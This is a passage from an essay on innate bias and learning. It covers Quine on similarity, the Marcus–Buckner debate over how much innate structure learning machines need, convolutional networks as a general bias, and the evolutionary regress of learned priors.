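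Selection can even favour an inaccurate rule. Suppose an animal uses 1 unit of energy to run from a snake-like shape and loses 1,000 units if it is bitten. If one such shape in 500 is a snake, an animal that ignores them all loses an average of 2 units per encounter. It does better to run every time, which uses only 1 unit per encounter, although it is wrong 499 times out of 500.

Quine accepted that we start with an innate sense of similarity and that science replaces it with better standards. A marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but it is more closely related to the kangaroo. Evolution also can't have tested green against grue, because the date at which they differ hasn't arrived.

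### What should engineers build in?

The old dispute between nativists and empiricists now extends to the design of learning machines. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a nativist, writes cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of algorithms, forms of representation, innate knowledge and experience. He says empiricists set r and k to zero, reduce a to a minimum and leave everything else to experience.

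Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, replies that hardly any empiricist has held this view. John Locke and David Hume denied that people have innate ideas, but assumed innate abilities such as memory and imagination. As Quine remarked, even strict behaviourists relied on many innate mechanisms. In Buckner's view, empiricists and nativists really disagree about whether the innate equipment is general or specific to a subject. Nativists think that learning also requires concepts or learning systems for subjects such as number, tools or living things. Buckner defends a moderate empiricism, which holds that the mind forms its first concepts by applying general-purpose transformations to sensory input.

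Convolution is his main example of a general bias. A convolutional network looks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. In a 32 × 32 pixel image, a 3 × 3 pixel detector fits in 30 × 30 = 900 positions. A network with a separate detector at each position would have to learn 8,100 numbers, while a convolutional one learns 9 and uses them everywhere. This builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears, but no knowledge of particular objects such as cows. The same method works on sounds. Marcus counts the assumption as innate knowledge, while Buckner considers it compatible with empiricism because it applies to so many kinds of data.

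The line between general and specific structure is hard to draw in practice. DeepMind said that its program for learning the board game Go started from a blank slate, but Marcus pointed out that its designers had given it a method for searching through possible moves and had adjusted parts of the network to the game. Buckner accepts the search method, which suits many other problems, but finds the adjustments more suspect. The two-position memory in Liu and colleagues' orbit network is a similar case. The Go program also had the rules, which amount to a complete ontology of Go.

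Buckner hopes to settle the dispute by building machines on both principles and comparing them. He argues that general methods have so far succeeded at many tasks where systems with hand-written knowledge repeatedly failed. This is strong evidence that a machine can learn useful categories without an innate theory of the subject, but weaker evidence that those categories capture deep regularities, because engineers mostly measured success with ordinary tests, which can miss shortcuts. Language models are also a poor test of the question. They may need little built-in knowledge of objects and causes because their training text already contains so much of what people know about them.

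### Where does a learner's history begin?

Suppose nativists are right and babies are born with a concept of an object. An empiricist can answer that evolution acquired the concept from experience, through the successes and failures of many animals. A nativist can then ask what enabled evolution to learn. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to evolution too, so it must have had a bias that suited our world. For example, offspring resemble their parents, and most mutations make only small changes. This process works only if a design that succeeded in one generation is likely to succeed in the next.

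Whether people learn the difference between deep and accidental regularities "from data alone" therefore depends on how far back we count the data. If we count only from birth, they do not, because even empiricists accept that newborns have a good deal of structure. But most of that structure is itself a result of past data if we count from the first living things.

The size of the genome limits how much detail could have been passed on in this way. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or 6 billion bits, while Buckner cites an estimate of 100 trillion adjustable connections in the brain. That is about one bit for every 17,000 connections, so genes cannot specify the connections one by one. Buckner follows the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in thinking that they more probably specify general patterns of wiring. This limits how much knowledge can be innate, but it doesn't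 rule out innate knowledge of any particular subject. Spiders build webs without being taught, so a genome can evidently encode some very specific skills.

Models also benefit from earlier learning by evolution and by researchers, even when they start training from random numbers. Researchers developed convolutional networks partly from studies of the visual system in animals, which evolution had shaped. They then kept the designs that did well in years of experiments.

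A process can arrive at the distinction between accidental and deep regularities without starting from a background ontology. Mutation and selection began without any account of objects, kinds or causes, yet they produced people, who can often tell a cow from its meadow and a law from a coincidence. But evolution drew on an enormous range of environments, in which animals acted and lived or died by the results. A program trained on one fixed, shuffled set of photographs has none of this unless its designers pass some of it on.

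The regress does not settle how much of this history a machine would have to repeat. It might need far less than evolution did, since it can change its rules deliberately without waiting for a new generation. There would still be no guarantee that its rules would work outside the settings it had learned from, just as millions of years of experience with insects did not prepare frogs for pellets.
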